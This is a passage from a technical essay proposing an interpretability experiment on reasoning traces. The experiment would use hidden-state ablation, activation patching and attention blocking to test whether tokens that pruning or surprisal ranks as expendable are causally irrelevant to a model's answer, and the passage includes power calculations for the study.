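Zhao, Sun and colleagues, whose True-Thinking Score came up earlier, tried something similar. They derived a direction from steps with high and low scores, then put an error into a step and shifted its hidden states along that direction. In some cases, a model that had answered correctly despite the error now followed it. Shifting the other way could make a model that had followed the error ignore it. They compared this with using random directions and with rescaling the attention to the step. So directions like this can affect whether a model uses a step, although the shifts may be much larger than any that occur in a normal run.

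A successful test of the probe's direction would show only that the model uses its estimate of a sentence's importance. The sentence's content is held in a different part of the hidden state. The model could give "she" a very low importance score and still store part of a sum at that token. Changing the score would not change what is stored.

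## Which experiment would separate low likelihood-based importance from causal irrelevance?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have ranked the tokens of a reasoning trace by greedy pruning or surprisal and then changed the hidden states at the ranked positions. The experiment below is therefore a proposal, though most of its parts come from existing work.

Zhao and colleagues, who developed the MIST score, came closest to running this experiment. They set the hidden states at individual reasoning tokens to zero, but they don't report how large the effects were for the tokens that greedy pruning or surprisal would remove first. They approximate most of their scores from how the answer's likelihood responds to a tiny change in a hidden state. Of the tokens in the top 30% by approximate necessity, 72% were also in the top 30% when the researchers zeroed the states. This approximation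 may be good enough for shortening traces, but it is too rough to show that a particular token had no effect.

In *Back from the Future*, Gould and van den Hengel (2026) remove the cache entries of tokens that are easy to predict from the text after them. To find these tokens, they run the model with its attention reversed, so each position can read only later ones. Surprisal uses the text before a token, so the two scores can pick different tokens. The method roughly matched or beat other ways of saving memory. But a model may perform well without an old entry because it has already read that entry.

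*ForesightKV* (2026) reports that removing cache entries from Qwen3-4B raised the loss (the average surprisal) proportionally more for predictable tokens than for unpredictable ones. The resulting errors often involved numbers, symbols and names from earlier in the text. So a token may be predictable only because the model can read earlier states. The result doesn't show whether the model later uses the predictable token's own states. Proportional increases also exaggerate small changes, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 triples the loss.

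### The model and the problems

The experiment should use the same model to write the traces, compute the rankings and test the interventions. Otherwise, a token could rank as expendable under one model but affect another model's computation.

Llama-3.1-8B would be a reasonable choice. Singh and Hakkani-Tür have already pruned its GSM8K traces, and it solves 82% of the problems with a trace but fewer than one in ten without one. Researchers could exclude problems that the model can solve straight from the question by using the rule from Nikankin and colleagues, which keeps only those that the model gets wrong without a trace in at least four of five attempts. The results would then apply only to problems that need a trace.

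The experiment should also prevent the model from copying the answer from the trace. Nikankin and colleagues deleted the sentences that stated the answer, but this gives the model a trace it didn't generate. A better test would leave the trace intact and measure the answer's probability where the answer first appears. In the clips trace, that means measuring the probability of 72 right after "48 + 24 =" and testing only the tokens before that point.

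All interventions should leave the question intact. When Wang and colleagues kept only the most recent cache entries, Qwen3-4B got 25% of MATH-500 problems right. Keeping the question as well raised accuracy to 84%. If some control tokens came from the question, they could make any reasoning token look unimportant by comparison.

### Choosing the tokens

Greedy pruning ranks only the tokens it deletes, so to find the highest-ranked ones, the researchers would have to keep deleting after the trace reaches 70% of its original length, perhaps until 10% remains. For a 250-token trace, this takes about 31,000 passes, compared with 16,000 when pruning stops at 70%.

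They could then test three groups of ten tokens from each trace:

- **Low-ranked:** ten tokens from the first tenth that the ranking removes.
- **High-ranked:** ten tokens from the last tenth.
- **Matched:** for each low-ranked token, a random token of the same kind and at a similar position that the ranking keeps for longer.

Without the matched group, comparing low-ranked with high-ranked tokens would mostly mean comparing pronouns with digits. Singh and Hakkani-Tür's six labels could define the kinds of token to match. Greedy pruning removes most pronouns early, so the match for "she" may have to come from another trace.

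Position matters because the model has fewer chances to make up for losing a token near the answer. Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EpiKV*, also found that changes in hidden states grow or shrink over a trace, regardless of what the tokens contribute. They warn that pooling whole traces overstates how well such signals rank tokens within a trace.

One set of interventions could test several rankings, because the effect of changing the states at "she" doesn't depend on which method ranked the token. The researchers could rank the same tokens by JOINT, ANS and surprisal, and focus on those that one method would remove early and another would keep.

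### The interventions

Each intervention below leaves the model with different ways to reach the answer. The examples use "she" in the clips trace.

| Intervention | What the researchers do | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete and rescore | Remove "she" and recompute everything after it | Other text that implies the same thing |
| Replace with filler | Put a dot in place of "she" | Other text, and a position to compute at |
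| Ablate the states | Keep the word, but replace its hidden states | Other text, and anything the replacement has in common with the original |
| Block the answer's attention | Stop the position that writes 72 from reading "she" | Copies at positions in between |
| Block all later attention | Stop every later position from reading "she" | Other text that implies the same thing |
| Patch towards a known answer | Insert states from a version of the problem with other numbers | Other text with the original numbers |
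| Resample | Replace "she" with "Natalia" and let the model write the rest | Any new route to the answer |

The filler should have as many tokens as the word it replaces, so that later words keep their positions. It also makes sense to try more than one filler. Kolawole and Smith overwrote 32 tokens at a time and had the model answer again, first using an end-of-text marker as the filler and then three others. Largely the same stretches mattered with each filler, but some of the correlations they found were weaker with the other three.

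When the researchers block all later attention, they should recompute every state after "she" with the block in place, because Zhou and colleagues showed how much information can otherwise survive in those states.

Resampling needs a forced replacement, because a model will hardly ever generate an alternative to a very predictable token. Testing 30 tokens per trace, with 50 continuations for the original token and 50 for the replacement, would require 3,000 continuations, or about 375,000 generated tokens if half of a 250-token trace remains on average.

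### A known answer for a pronoun

The hidden states at "she" may contain a number even though the word doesn't, so we may be able to predict what answer a patch there should produce. The dots in Brauer and colleagues' experiments had no meaning, yet when the researchers copied states between questions that differed in one value, they could predict the resulting answer.

The same should work for the clips problem. Suppose a second version has 52 clips in April, so its trace contains 26 for May and a total of 78. The researchers copy the keys and values at "she" from this run into the original one. They then check which wrong answers become more likely after "48 + 24 =":

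| Number stored at "she" | Wrong answer that should become more likely |
|---|---|
| May's sales | 48 + 26 = 74 |
| April's sales | 52 + 24 = 76 |
| The total | 78 |

If the score for 74 rises but the scores for 73 and 75 don't, the patch has probably carried May's sales into the calculation, because general disruption wouldn't explain a rise in 74 alone. The model may still answer 72 because the written numbers are in its context, so the researchers should look at the scores of the wrong answers as well as the final answer. They should also copy from runs that ended correctly. In Brauer and colleagues' test with 100 dots, the patched model gave the other question's answer in 22% of cases, instead of 13%, when the other run had been right and the original wrong.

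A failed patch would be weaker evidence. "She" may have helped the model set up the next sentence without storing any number.

### Testing tokens together

The researchers should ablate the low-ranked tokens one at a time and then all at once, and compare the result with matched sets of the same size. Let $E_i$ be how far the right answer's lead over its closest rival falls, in logits, when token $i$ is ablated. Let $E(S)$ be the fall when the whole set $S$ is ablated. The difference is

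$$I(S) = E(S) - \sum_{i \in S} E_i$$

If $I(S)$ is well above zero, the tokens can substitute for each other, as the two 24s can. If many small effects add up to a large one, $I(S)$ is close to zero but $E(S)$ is large. The ten positions that each added 0.6 to the lead, in the earlier example of shared storage, would show this pattern. The set is causally relevant in both cases.

Running the test in reverse also helps. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why with two simple circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If an output needs both A and B, breaking either one changes it. If either is enough, breaking only one has no effect on it, but restoring one in a run where both are broken brings the output back. An experimenter could therefore ablate the states of all reasoning tokens before the answer, then restore only those of the low-ranked tokens.

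If the answer returns, those states contain enough information to produce it, but the model may not have used them for that in the original run. A restored state has already taken in information from earlier tokens, so restoring the state at "she" might bring back a 24 that the model originally read from another position.

Ablating the whole trace is also a useful check on the method. If this barely affected the answer, we could learn little from harmless ablations of single tokens about how the model uses a trace it needs. *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026) describes a similar check for models that answer questions about images. Blocking one patch usually had a small effect, but blocking the whole image lowered the right answer's log probability by 8.1 for one model and 9.9 for another.

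### What the results would mean

In this table, "harmful" means more harmful than the same intervention on matched tokens, except in the row that compares the two directly.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Deletion is harmless, but ablating the states is harmful | The model used the token and can replace it in a new run |
| Deletion is harmful, but filler is harmless | The model needed a position there, or the deletion made the text odd |
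| Blocking the answer's attention is harmless, but blocking all later attention is harmful | The information reached the answer through other positions |
| Single ablations are harmless, but ablating the set is harmful | The tokens share information or back each other up |
| Tests with fixed text are harmless, but resampling changes the answer | The token steered what the model wrote next |
| A patch makes the predicted wrong answer more likely | The token's states held that number, and the model could use it |
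| Ablation does equal harm at low-ranked and matched tokens | The ranking doesn't find less-used tokens, or the ablation is generally disruptive |
| Everything is harmless, and the checks on the method succeed | The tokens were probably irrelevant to this outcome |

The first result would be the clearest evidence that the model uses tokens ranked as expendable, but it could also come from poorly chosen substitute states. It would be much more convincing if patching the same tokens towards a known answer made the model produce that answer.

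The last result would still have limits, because a token that doesn't affect the answer might affect the units, the length of the trace or whether the model checks its work. High-ranked tokens might also duplicate the information in low-ranked ones, which would hide the effect of ablating the low-ranked tokens. Researchers could test for this by removing restated numbers from the trace and repeating the ablations, although they could never try every combination.

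### Which states to put in

The simplest way to replace a token's states is to set them to zero, but zeros are unlike the states a model normally processes. Zhao and colleagues warn that changing a token's states in every layer at once may make the disruption worse. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average state over many texts slightly better than zero, but they generally recommend using states from a run on another prompt.

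Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the way a prompt is corrupted can change the conclusion. They corrupted prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" either by adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark or by replacing it with "The Colosseum". Then they restored the original states a few layers at a time to see where GPT-2 XL recovered the right city. The largest effect was two to five times as high with noise as with the other landmark. In another task, noise made a normally helpful attention head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacement instead.

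States from another run have a different weakness. They can reveal only the effects of what differs between the two runs. If the second run has the same numbers but a different name, patching at "she" can't show whether the model stored a number there. The proposed experiment therefore needs at least two kinds of substitute. States from the same problem with different numbers would test whether the model stored specific values. States at a "she" in an unrelated problem would remove everything specific to the clips problem but keep what the word carries in both.

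For each substitute, the researchers could copy the keys and values in every layer from a single run, so that the layers are at least consistent with one another. Keys also encode a token's position, so the word should be at the same position in both runs.

Researchers could also patch one layer at a time to find out where the model reads the information, but the right layer varies between models. Chauhan and colleagues found that keeping only the hidden states at punctuation was enough for the model to answer in three layers of Google's Gemma, but only in the first and last layers of a small DeepSeek model. If researchers try every layer and report the largest effect, they will overstate it. They should choose the layer using half of the traces and test it on the other half.

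### What to measure

Checking whether the answer changes gives a result that is easy to understand, but it misses small effects. Measuring the answer's probability can also miss small effects when that probability starts close to 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference in logits between the right answer and a rival, partly because probability can fail to detect parts of a model that make the answer worse.

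This measure can also detect a token's effect when backups, other parts of the model, compensate for its ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups usually restore only part of what the model loses, such as the 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured. Suppose the model's answer leads by 6 logits, 0.5 of which comes from one token, and backups restore 70% of that 0.5 after the token is ablated. The lead falls by 0.15 to 5.85, which is measurable, but the answer stays the same and its probability falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

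A larger lead doesn't guarantee a better answer, though. In Zhou and colleagues' test of updated quantities, hiding the old record made six of the eight models lose a total of 198 complete answers. In all 198 cases, the model still gave the right answer a higher likelihood than the outdated one. In 103 of them, it wrote the right answer first and then failed to stop.

Kolawole and Smith found something similar when they removed cache entries from reasoning models. At tight memory limits, most of the extra errors came from models that looped until they ran out of space. In one case, the model reached the right answer, restated it hundreds of times, and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit.

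Researchers should let the model finish after each intervention on its states, and count wrong answers separately from runs that never end. If ablating a token makes the model loop, the token may have helped end the text without contributing to the calculation.

### How many tokens are enough?

Suppose ablation changes the answer for 5% of matched tokens and 10% of high-ranked ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

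$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

tokens, where $p_1 = 0.05$, $p_2 = 0.10$ and $\bar{p}$ is their average. This gives about 435 tokens per group.

But the formula assumes that the tokens are independent, and results from the same trace are correlated. If the model can barely solve a problem, almost any ablation may change its answer. With $m$ tokens per trace and a correlation of $r$ between their results, the required number of tokens is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)r$. For ten tokens per trace and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 830 tokens from 83 traces.

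The error bars should also allow for this. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), which patches hidden states at whitespace and punctuation, computes its error bars by resampling whole prompts 1,000 times. The equivalent here would be to resample whole traces rather than single tokens.

Researchers can use a paired test to compare two interventions on the same tokens, such as deletion and ablation. The test counts only the tokens for which exactly one intervention changed the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text edits with patches this way.

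Showing that two groups are alike takes much more data than showing that they differ. Suppose ablation changes the answer for 5% of both low-ranked and matched tokens. The researchers would need about 2,030 independent tokens per group, or nearly 390 traces after the same correction, to have an 80% chance of showing that the true rates are within two percentage points of each other. At the speed that Singh and Hakkani-Tür report, ranking the tokens in these traces would take about 15 hours on one H100 chip, so the experiment is feasible for a model of this size.

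Even if ablation changed no answers for 435 independent low-ranked tokens, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 0.7%. A 250-token trace has 25 tokens in its lowest-ranked tenth. At that rate, if the effects were independent, about one trace in six would have at least one of these tokens whose ablation changes the answer.
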